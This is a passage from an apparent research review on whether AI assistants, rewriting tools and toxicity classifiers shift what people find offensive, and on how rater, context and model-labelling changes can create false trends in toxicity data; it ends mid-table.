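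Like Teng and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues measured general moral judgement, mostly with dilemmas about serious harm. An opinion about sarcasm may be less firm than one about sacrificing a life, but it might also be harder to change by argument if reactions to rudeness depend more on how a remark makes people feel.

### From long arguments to short refusals

Everyday refusals should be less persuasive than these conversations. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, participants averaged 49 exchanges with an assistant, and Teng's participants spent 20 minutes discussing the four acts. A refusal is usually a sentence or two long, and one that gives no reasons leaves the user no argument to remember two weeks later. The researchers also paid or recruited people to think about moral questions, whereas someone who wants a put-down may just reword the request or try a different assistant.

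Teng and colleagues point out that small influences could add up to a larger effect when repeated across many people, and cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Multiplying their results by that number would be a mistake, though, because their chatbot did something ordinary assistants mostly don't do. Many users may also never see this kind of refusal because they never ask for anything offensive. Explanations such as the note on "all lives matter" could reach more people, because users can prompt them with an innocent question.

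The direction of an assistant's influence matters as much as its size. Teng's chatbot made strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter, which across a population would reduce disagreement but might barely change the average judgement. An assistant with the same default rules for everyone is more like those that Lyu and colleagues built, which pushed all their users the same way. Even a weak push in one direction could shift the average if enough people received it often enough.

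None of these three studies is a direct test. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to assistants that write borderline put-downs on request, refuse without explanation, or refuse with a reason. Some weeks later, the same people would take a survey with no visible connection to the assistant. They would rate how offensive they found those put-downs and some new ones, and estimate how most other people would rate them. If only the estimates changed, users would have learned a norm from the assistant without coming to share it.

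The results would probably differ between kinds of remark. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant must refuse to insult people for their race or sexuality, but it may write a personal insult when a user asks for one. Users who followed this example would judge insults about race or sexuality more strictly and personal insults more leniently. The zinger is a personal insult, because it mocks someone's wit rather than their identity. A reader who saw the news site hide such remarks and then watched an assistant write one would get opposite signals from two AI systems about the same kind of joke.

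## How rewriting tools and filters change the words people use

An assistant that declines to write a sarcastic put-down may offer a polite reply instead. A reader commenting on a news site might then post "I wasn't convinced by that argument" rather than "Another great 'zinger'". The comment is milder, but the reader may still think just as poorly of the other commenter, and the change doesn't show that anyone now finds sarcasm more offensive.

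Researchers can mistake a change in wording for a change in what raters find offensive. In an invented example, 10% of raters find a zinger offensive and 5% object to the polite version. If rewriting tools cut the zinger's share of such replies from 80% one year to 20% in a later year, the average share of raters who object falls from 9% to 6%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers could avoid this mistake by asking raters about both wordings in both years.

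| What changed between 2017 and 2026 | Raters objecting to the zinger | Raters objecting to the polite version |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the polite wording more often | 10%, then 10% | 5%, then 5% |
| Blunt wording sounds ruder | 10%, then 30% | 5%, then 5% |
| People mind any criticism of another commenter | 10%, then 30% | 5%, then 20% |

Rewriting tools and filters first change the words people use. They could later change what people find offensive if blunt wording became rare enough to stand out, or if people came to agree with what software had helped them write.

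### Suggested replies and rewrites

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States to chat online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. On every other turn, it suggested three ways to rephrase the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

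The assistant offered rewrites regardless of a message's tone, so the experiment tested softer wording in general rather than a way to fix insults. The paper reports that people accepted two thirds of the suggestions (1,798 of 2,742), but it also counts only 899 replaced messages, so the true rate is unclear. The rewritten messages contained more hedges, agreement and positive emotion than the originals. The mix of topics didn't detectably change, but a message can still be about background checks while making a much weaker claim about them.

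Partners of people who had received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents in general. In full-length chats, which included only 44% of participants, that difference was about 6 points, but this figure is reliable only if the assistant didn't influence who stayed. The assistant had no detectable effect on views about gun policy. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the other effects had lasted.

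Argyle and colleagues did not ask what people found offensive. Someone who gets used to respectful replies might find the next blunt one ruder, but only if the effect outlasts the conversation.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who see polite suggestions start to write more politely themselves. The suggestions were smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. In the first experiment, 219 pairs discussed a policy issue, and the researchers randomly gave some participants access to Google's smart replies, which made up 14.3% of all messages. People with access sent more positive messages on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the smart replies.

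In the second experiment, 291 pairs were split into four groups, which received Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were 0.35 standard deviations more negative than those with positive suggestions. When the researchers left out the suggested messages, the tone hardly differed between the groups. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises an earlier study that also found that smart replies were unusually positive but that users' own messages didn't become more positive.

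In the first experiment, participants' own writing was more positive when their partners used more smart replies, which is one sign of influence. At the average rate of use, the estimated effect was about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the second experiment did not support it.

Hohenstein and colleagues also found that people rated a partner as less cooperative the more smart replies they believed the partner had used, even though actual use improved the ratings. If readers come to suspect that software wrote most polite messages, politeness may impress them less.

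Newer tools change much more than a short reply. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared people's revisions of their own essays with revisions by three language models. It measured how far each revision's mix of words moved from the original draft, with 0 meaning no change. People's revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while those by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored nearly three times as high. A writer who asks for a light edit may therefore send a text written largely in words that aren't their own.

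Suggestions can also change opinions when they contain arguments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than those of people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect.

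Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because these people were not a random group.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group's views stayed the same. Warning participants about the bias beforehand, or telling them afterwards, made no difference. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had found a similar shift in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), when 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term changes.

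The assistant in the gun-law chats was meant to change a message's tone but not its point, and participants' policy views did not change. Williams-Ceci's assistant, by contrast, supplied the points themselves. Softer wording alone may therefore have little effect on people's opinions, although the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether participants were talking to an opponent or writing an essay.

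Opinions about rudeness might be a special case, since suggesting a softer version implies that the original was too harsh. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that people who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating the suggested ones. Someone who repeatedly compares a curt reply with a gentler one might come to find curtness offensive. Williams-Ceci also mentions the theory that people infer their attitudes from what they write, which would have the same result. No evidence from offensiveness ratings supports either idea.

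### Model vocabulary in unscripted speech

Early versions of ChatGPT were known for overusing words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". These words then became more common in published writing, but that may only be because people were pasting in text from ChatGPT. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Researchers have turned to unscripted speech because speakers cannot paste text into a live conversation.

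Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 1,326 podcast episodes from before and after 2022, with equal numbers from each podcast. Of the 20 model-typical words they found, 14 became more common and six less so, and the average rise was roughly 23%. Synonyms of those words, such as "explore" for "delve", showed no significant overall change. This makes a general drift towards formal speech a less likely explanation, but the model-typical words may already have been gaining popularity, and the researchers leave the cause open.

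Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, went further towards separating ChatGPT's influence from ordinary language change. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, which they screened for unscripted conversation. They scored each word by how strongly OpenAI's models favoured it when editing human writing. For each favoured word, they then chose comparison words for which the models showed almost no preference, and weighted them so that their combined frequency matched the favoured word's history before ChatGPT. They used the later combined frequency of these comparison words to estimate how often people would have said the favoured word without ChatGPT.

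In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than expected from the use of comparison words. The gap was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result could more easily be due to chance. Sports podcasts showed no increase.

Yakura and colleagues tested several alternative explanations:

- If favoured words had already been rising, the same analysis should find a jump at earlier dates. It found none at 28 dates whose follow-up period ended before ChatGPT's release.
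- If all vocabulary had been shifting, the strength of the models' preferences shouldn't matter. Words the models favoured more strongly rose more, and 28 of the 36 most favoured words increased, 13 of them clearly.
- If news or new technology had caused the rise, the words should relate to current events, as "vaccine" and "prompt" do. "Boast" and "meticulous" have no such connection.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned which of two synonyms the chatbot used, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without noticing, but it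 tested them only minutes later, and with words like "mug" and "cup" that few people feel strongly about.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level estimated from the comparison words. By then, many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. The data can't show which of these mattered more. Other words, including "boast" and "showcase", stayed above their estimated levels.

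None of this research concerned rude or polite language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the model, as the likely source of the overused words. If those ratings also reward gentle phrasing, users might pick up that phrasing too.

Blunt phrasing could come to sound ruder by becoming rare, but only if gentle phrasing replaced it. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids did not become less common in speech. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that claiming people are losing alternatives requires evidence that their own language has become less diverse. So far there is evidence that models add words to people's vocabulary, but not that they drive others out.

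### Words coined to avoid filters

Filters can give people a more direct reason to change their words. Algospeak is language people use to get past automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives examples such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", "seggs" for "sex" and "Opposite of Love" for "hate". Users who write this way still want to express the same thought and expect readers to recognise it.

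The linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, an Illinois radio programme, that "unalive" came from a 2013 Spider-Man meme, so it didn't start as a way around a filter. People discussing mental health on TikTok later began using it to share their experiences. In 2024, a Seattle museum wrote that the musician Kurt Cobain had "unalived himself".

"Unalive" has also appeared in school essays. Aleksic, quoted in Grammarphobia (2024), says teachers have told him about pupils writing that Hamlet contemplates "unaliving himself". He thinks these pupils, who have no ban to avoid, use the word because it makes death easier to discuss. In CKPG Today's *Online, 'unalive' means death or suicide*, a therapist in Washington, D.C. says clients use the word aloud, and worries that avoiding direct language could contribute to a culture of silence.

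These anecdotes don't show how common the word is offline. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) provide less selective evidence in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*. They analysed more than six million pieces of text that teenagers had typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. Their paraphrased examples include "sewerslidal", a disguised spelling of "suicidal". The examples show that such spellings occur in the everyday typing of teenagers at raised risk of suicide, but not how often.

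People had reasons unrelated to moderation to change how they talked about suicide, so even widespread use of "unalive" would not show that filters had made "suicide" sound more offensive. In *Words Left Unspoken*, a study of people supporting someone who had survived a suicide attempt, some participants avoided the word "suicide" entirely. Charities had also campaigned against "committed suicide" because it implies a crime. Researchers could test whether filters also make direct wording sound harsher by asking pupils how harsh "killed himself" and "unalived himself" sound in the same sentence, then comparing pupils who use heavily filtered platforms with those who don't.

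### The euphemism treadmill

A polite substitute can itself become an insult. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as technical terms for people with intellectual disabilities. When these became insults, "mentally retarded" replaced them, and it later became offensive too. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this cycle the euphemism treadmill. People replace a word but keep their attitude to what it describes, so the new word gradually acquires the old one's stigma.

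A classifier trained on word lists might speed up the euphemism treadmill. When a platform blocks a word, users need a substitute at once, though they might otherwise have kept the old word until it came to sound offensive. Moderators can then add the substitute to the list, and users who know that a word is banned may conclude that it is shameful.

Part of this cycle already happens in posts that promote eating disorders. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users disguise banned terms, platforms ban the disguised versions, and users invent new ones. Some users adopt innocent tags such as "#edsheeran", which a platform can't block without hiding posts about the singer.

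However, a word can be replaced before most people come to find it offensive. Suppose a euphemism normally lasts 20 years before most people find it offensive, but a platform blocks each new one after two. People could go through ten euphemisms in those 20 years, and raters might find all ten harmless because none had been used long enough to acquire a stigma.

A classifier might also slow the euphemism treadmill. If it removed only hostile uses of a substitute, people would mostly see the word in neutral sentences and have less reason to associate it with contempt. A word list that nobody updated could also keep one substitute in use for years, since people would have no need to invent another. But the list would still block the older word even if the people that word once insulted had reclaimed it.

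These effects are hypotheses that no published study appears to have tested. The decline in the use of "delve" is at best a loose parallel, because people may have dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot, which is embarrassing rather than offensive. A direct test would compare substitute words that platforms had blocked with similar ones they had not, asking people every year how offensive each word sounded in the same sentence.

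### Removing remarks or rewriting them

Moderation also affects which subjects people see discussed. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated stricter moderation on 5 million US political tweets. They used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then compared the collection before and after removing the tweets that Perspective scored above a threshold.

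Their measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, combines a change in the average with a change in variety. For a single number per tweet, the formula is:

D = (m₁ − m₂)² / [4(v₁ + v₂)] + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) / (2√(v₁v₂))]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages before and after removal, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances, which measure how spread out the tweets are. D is zero if neither the average nor the variance changes. If the average stays the same but the variance halves, D is about 0.03.

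With a threshold of 0.8, the simulation removed 3% of the tweets. This distorted the collection about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which removed 6% of the tweets. Deleting the same number of tweets at random caused almost no distortion. About 96% of the effect came from changes in variety, and the remaining tweets were less varied.

The filter was most likely to remove insults against politicians, but it was also much more likely to remove tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter than most other tweets. Habibi and colleagues cite research showing that moderation can wrongly target people who describe their own experiences of racism. A reader of the filtered collection would see less abuse but also less discussion of race, and might conclude that other people avoid the subject.

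The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite toxic tweets instead of removing them. The tweets' average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and rewriting them changed the collection less than removing them had. The advantage was smallest for the most toxic tweets, many of which contained little besides insults.

Habibi and colleagues say that the rewrites keep the main message, and report an average similarity of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1 between the originals and the new versions. That figure is less reassuring than it looks because, as they warn when discussing other uses of this kind of similarity score, features common to most texts strongly influence it.

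In some of the paper's examples, rewriting changes the message. One tweet called the prophet Muhammad a rapist and a murderer. The rewrite replaces these accusations with the statement that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones". In another example, a tweet proposed putting "all Obamas people" on an island together and listed gay people, Black people and Mexicans among them. The rewrite keeps the proposal but refers to "LGBTQ+ individuals". The idea is still hostile, but the wording is more respectful, so a classifier that relied on offensive words could miss it.

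Removal and rewriting could therefore affect readers differently, because removal makes some subjects rarer, while rewriting keeps more of them in circulation but makes blunt phrasing rarer. By the range-frequency formula, people who mostly read rewritten posts might find a blunt one ruder, even if they were used to the opinion it expressed. The simulation can't test this because it didn't involve readers or model changes in how users write. Twitter had already moderated the tweets, so the results show the effect of adding a stricter filter to an existing one.

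## What a second round of labels records

In the zinger example, the news site shows its old comment to new raters in 2026, and more raters object than in 2017. Because the wording is the same, changes in how people write can't explain the increase, but several other things can.

| What differs in the second round | How it could make more raters object to the zinger |
|---|---|
| The raters | The site hires people who were always stricter |
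| The instructions | The old question asked about "toxic" comments and the new one asks about "offensive" ones |
| The context | New raters also see the friendly comment that the zinger answered |
| The meaning of words | "Amusing fellow" has become a stock insult |
| The norm | People have lost patience with sarcasm for reasons unrelated to AI |
| The models' influence | Years of filtering have made sarcasm stand out, or some raters copy an assistant's answer |

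The percentage of raters who object combines all of these, and estimating the share of each takes further data, such as comparison groups.

### Raters, votes and context

Replacing a single rater can change the results considerably. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes several rounds in which people labeled texts for stigma, which is related to offensiveness but not the same. When a newcomer replaced one of three experienced annotators, agreement fell from 62% to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the newcomer's labels raises the average from about 27% to 40%, which readers could mistake for a change in attitudes if they didn't check who gave each label.

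Raters can also change how they label during a single project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in eight batches. Agreement among them fell by more than 32 points across the batches, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They mostly disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and two of them showed signs of labelling without much thought.

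The number of raters matters because researchers usually combine several votes into one label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that comments in one of Jigsaw's datasets had from 3 to 4,936 raters each. One objection from three raters gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.33, while 100 objections from 1,000 raters give it a score of 0.10.

Labeling a comment toxic when at least half of its raters object creates a similar problem. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would object to a remark. If four of them rate it, as with most Civil Comments texts, the chance that at least two object is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 35%. If ten rate it, the chance that at least five object is about 15%. A second round with more raters would label fewer such remarks toxic even if nobody's views had changed.

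Context can change labels too. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia analysed tweets that the same group of raters had labelled twice, three months apart. The second time, the raters also saw up to five earlier tweets from the conversation. The majority label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of these changes were from toxic to non-toxic.

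One of the researchers read all 1,070 changed cases and judged that the context had helped in 55% of them. In 21%, the raters had misjudged the tweet the first time, and in 10% they misjudged it the second time, perhaps because the context misled them. The remaining 14% were so unclear that either label was arbitrary. By this count, about 4% of all the labels changed for reasons that had little to do with context. But the estimate relies on one person's opinion of the correct label, and in a study of changing norms there may be no single correct label.

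Seeing the context can make raters stricter as well as more lenient. Anuchitanukul and colleagues cite an experiment with 250 Wikipedia comments in which showing the context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. Yue and Vance report the opposite pattern for a set of replies in Civil Comments. The original raters, who saw the replies alone, called 7.2% of them toxic, while a second group, who also saw the comment each reply answered, called 1.2% of them toxic. The two groups were different people, so context may not explain the whole gap.

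A word's meaning can change while the norm stays the same. For example, an old medical text may call a child "mentally retarded", which was then a technical term. Readers then and now might object equally to insulting disabled children, but the new labels would be stricter because readers now take the term as an insult.

### Civil Comments in 2017, 2022 and 2023

Dutta and colleagues compared three sets of toxicity labels for Civil Comments, which they date to 2017, 2022 and 2023. Crowd workers provided the first set. The second came from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither. For the third, the researchers recruited ten people with experience of labelling subjective material.

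They measured how far raters agreed within each group and between groups, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Raters who disagree among themselves will also tend to disagree with outsiders, so the researchers adjusted for this. Their figures follow the formula:

Normalised agreement = agreement between A and B / √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

For the 2017 raters and the 2022 control group, this gives 0.117 / √(0.136 × 0.240), or 0.65. A value near 1 means people disagree with the other group about as much as with their own.

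| Raters | Agreement within the group | Normalised agreement with the 2017 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, crowd workers | 0.14 | – |
| 2022, control group | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 2022, African American raters | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2022, LGBTQ raters | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 2023, six experts with at least five years' experience | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2023, four experts with one year's experience | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that raters' backgrounds mattered more than the year. The 2022 groups had normalised agreement of 0.80 to 0.84 with one another, well above their agreement with the 2017 raters. That gap alone could reflect a change in opinion over five years, but a steady change would have put the 2023 experts closest to the 2022 raters. Instead, the experts agreed with the 2017 raters more than any of the 2022 groups did. Their normalised agreement with the 2022 control group was only 0.19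 for the more experienced experts and 0.42 for the others.

That may be right, but each round had both a new date and new raters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The experts also had to explain each rating in writing and say whether the comment would make them leave the discussion, which may have affected their answers.

The third round was also very small, with the experts rating only 50 comments (30 from the 2017 set and 20 from the 2022 set) that the researchers had picked to cover different levels of disagreement. The comparison with the 2022 raters may therefore depend on very few comments. The published figures also imply that the adjustment combined the experts' agreement on these 50 comments with the earlier raters' agreement across their full datasets. If the 50 were harder or easier to agree on than the rest, the normalised figures would be misleading.

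Agreement also does not show whether people became stricter. Two groups can disagree because one objects to more comments, or because they object to different ones. Researchers would have to compare the share of comments labeled toxic in each round to see a change in strictness, and even that share depends on whom they recruit. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters found Civil Comments texts more toxic than the control group did.

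### Surveys that repeat their questions

Broadcasting surveys are better for tracking change because regulators ask similar questions of samples that resemble the adult population. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority says the stricter answers in 2025 partly reversed a long trend towards tolerance of strong language. In the UK, Ofcom reported in October 2026 that audiences had become more tolerant of swearing but less accepting of discriminatory language.

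Yet Ofcom's survey also changed between rounds. Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio* reports that 368 people rated all 186 words on the list in February 2021. In 2026, at least 1,000 people rated each of 183 terms, and for the first time Ofcom gave each term separate ratings for before and after 9pm. So a word's new ratings may not be directly comparable with its old one.

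The UK surveys show that intolerance of discriminatory language was growing before Google launched Perspective in 2017. In September 2016, Ofcom (2016) reported that viewers and listeners were less tolerant than ever of discriminatory or racist language. Classifiers may have sped up or slowed this change, but Perspective can't have started it.

Both regulators ask about words and phrases in broadcasts, but the zinger contains no swear word or slur. If it offends people, it does so by its tone.

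### How models' influence enters the labels

Models can affect new labels through raters' past experience. Someone who has used filtered platforms and polite assistants for years may find the zinger more offensive than they otherwise would. The label then accurately records the rater's judgement, and the performative effect is the change in that judgement.

Most raters today have probably encountered AI moderation, an AI assistant, or both. Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026), a news report on the regulator's annual media survey, says that 89% of adult internet users in the UK use social media, and that 54% of adults, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24, use AI tools such as ChatGPT. Comparing users with non-users would not isolate the tools' effect, because non-users are older on average and may have different views about rudeness anyway.

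Models can also affect the labelling itself. A rater might paste a comment into a chatbot and copy the answer, labelling software might display a suggested label, or researchers might use a model in place of raters. In each case, the labels can change without anyone finding the comment more offensive.

Even occasional copying could distort the labels. Among Yue and Vance's non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, a single rater flagged 10% and Claude Haiku flagged 51%. If a quarter of raters copied Haiku's answers, the average share flagged would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 51%, or about 20%. The share would double even though no human judgement had changed.

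It is hard to establish how many raters copy a model's labels, partly because a one-word label has no writing style that could reveal its source. Unusually high agreement among raters might be a clue. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku twice on the same comments, only 2.4% of its flags changed, whereas human raters often disagree with one another. Raters who all copied one model would therefore seem exceptionally reliable. But clearer instructions can also raise agreement, so high agreement would not prove copying.

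Suggesting a label might have a weaker effect than copying one, because raters could reject the suggestion. But they might defer to it when unsure, which would matter most for borderline remarks like the zinger. To measure this, researchers could show a model's label to a randomly chosen half of the raters and compare their answers with the other half's.

### When raters see softened text

Software can also influence raters by changing the text they see. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool meant to protect moderators from abuse. They asked 80 Korean speakers to act as moderators for an invented news site. The participants rated the severity of 100 comments, half of which were hate speech, and decided whether to keep or delete each one.

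The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups. The first saw the original comments. The second saw comments with the target hidden, so a remark about women no longer showed whom it was about. The third saw comments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had softened the offensive phrases, for instance by changing Korea's "downfall" to its "embarrassing moment". The fourth saw comments with both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

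| Version of the comments | Average severity of the hate speech, from 1 to 5 | Share of hate speech deleted | Decisions that matched the dataset's labels | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 62% | 79% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 75% | 18 |
| Softened | 3.66 | 67% | 80% | 26 |
| Both changes, originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 79% | 25 |

Raters judged all three altered versions significantly less severe than the originals. The groups did not differ significantly in which comments they chose to keep or delete. Park and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce accuracy and contributed to a slight increase in the share of hate speech that people deleted.

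The experiment was too small to support either claim firmly. People who saw the originals deleted anywhere from 5% to 98% of the hate speech, and there were only 20 people per group. The 5-point difference between the softened and original versions is therefore compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 22. Softening may have changed decisions enough to matter in a second round of labels.

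Softening the phrases may also have changed people's reasons for their decisions. In interviews, participants who saw the original phrases often said they had looked for explicit insults, while some who saw softened versions said they had paid more attention to the comment's overall argument. Two groups could therefore delete the same number of comments while applying different standards.

If raters in a later round used such a tool, their severity ratings would probably fall while their decisions to delete might stay about the same. Researchers who looked only at severity ratings could mistake the softer wording for growing tolerance.

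### The retirement of Perspective

Even while Perspective was in use, its score for the same text could change, because Jigsaw retrained it without letting users choose an older version. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of text openings for testing language models. The texts were unchanged and no people judged them again, but about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

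Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, researchers will be unable to score new comments with the tool they used for old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts.

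Language models are the most likely replacements for crowd annotators, and their labels can be very different. If a researcher compared the crowd's labels in the data from Yue and Vance with new ones from Haiku, toxicity would appear to have roughly tripled, even though the texts were the same.

Using the same unchanged model for both rounds would avoid that jump but wouldn't reveal a change in people's views, because the model would give nearly the same answers in 2026 and 2030 even if those views had changed. A newer version might answer differently because its training data reflected new attitudes, or because its developer had changed how it was trained.

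### How high agreement can hide a false trend

Researchers usually check a model by comparing its labels with human ones, but labels from a model that passes this check can still produce a false trend. Yue and Vance showed this by examining whether comments become more toxic further down a chain of replies. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

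Haiku wrongly flags more comments deeper in a thread, mainly because it tends to flag the word "you" and deeper replies address other people more often. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, 23% of those that began a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. When the researchers compared comments with equal numbers of second-person words, the false rise disappeared.

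The researchers also edited comments to test whether the wording itself caused the false rise. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of it. All seven language models they tested were more likely to flag comments that used "you" often, though the effect on the trend varied and one model showed no clear false rise.

Two obvious remedies each made the false rise larger: telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, and giving it the comment that each reply answered. Scores from Detoxify, an older classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, barely changed with depth. A study that switched from a tool like Perspective to Haiku could therefore wrongly conclude from the change in scores that arguments had begun to escalate.

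The same comparison could use years instead of reply depth. Suppose human raters would call 10% of a site's comments toxic in each of seven years, and a model correctly flags 80% of those. In the first year, the model also flags 5% of the non-toxic comments. This error rate rises by one percentage point a year, perhaps because the site has introduced threaded replies and people say "you" more often.

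| Year | Toxic by human standards | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged | All comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 8% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 10% | 11% | 17.9% |

The model reports a rise of 0.9 points a year where human raters would see none. Its overall agreement with them is still respectable by the usual measure, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

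Across all seven years, the model and the raters agree on 90.8% of comments. Chance would produce 77.84% agreement, given how often each labels a comment toxic. Kappa is therefore (0.9080 − 0.7784) / (1 − 0.7784), or about 0.58. A single human rater in the Civil Comments data scored 0.43 against the majority of the other raters.

A model that makes few mistakes will have a high kappa but can still produce the wrong trend, depending on where those mistakes fall. Mistakes spread evenly over the years would only flatten a real trend, as long as the model flagged toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. Mistakes concentrated in later years create a rise, and few are needed because real trends are often small. Yue and Vance prove that even a model with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many Civil Comments texts as the crowd did, could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level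 to a rise of 1.65.

The standard correction for a model's errors can make a false trend larger. It divides the reported trend by the difference between the shares of toxic and non-toxic comments that the model flags. In the seven-year example, that gives 0.9 / (0.80 − 0.08), or 1.25 points a year, which is further from the true value of zero. The same correction more than doubled Haiku's false rise on Civil Comments, to 2.02 points per level.

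Human labels can expose the error in a trend over time if researchers use them to check the model separately in each year. A single check of the whole dataset would hide the rising error rate. Yue and Vance designed a method that picks the comments whose human labels would be most useful for estimating a trend. In their simulations, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's results had shown across 1.25 million comments.

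## How to separate the models' influence from independent change

Suppose researchers avoid every problem with raters, instructions and copied answers, so that their labels correctly show how many people objected to a remark in two different years. They still can't tell how much of the change a classifier caused. A simple equation shows why:

next year's N = N + e + b(m − N)

N is the share of people who find the remark offensive, and e is the independent change in a year. m is the share that the site's treatment of the remark implies. A site that always hides a remark treats it as one most people would object to, so m might be 0.80. b is the fraction of the gap between N and m that the classifier closes each year.

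If N starts at 0.40, with m = 0.80, b = 0.05 and e = 0.01, then in the first year independent change adds 1 percentage point and the classifier adds 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 2 points. The classifier's contribution shrinks as N approaches m, falling to 1.3 points in the sixth year. At the end of that year, N is about 0.56. Independent change alone would have raised it to 0.46, so the classifier caused 10 points of the 16-point rise.

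If the classifier had no influence (b = 0) and independent change were faster (e = 0.0265), N would still rise from 0.40 to 0.56 in six years. Two rounds of labels therefore fit both explanations equally well.

| Year | Classifier makes people stricter (b = 0.05, m = 0.80, e = 0.01) | Classifier has no influence (b = 0, e = 0.0265) | Classifier holds people back (b = 0.05, m = 0.20, e = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
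| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
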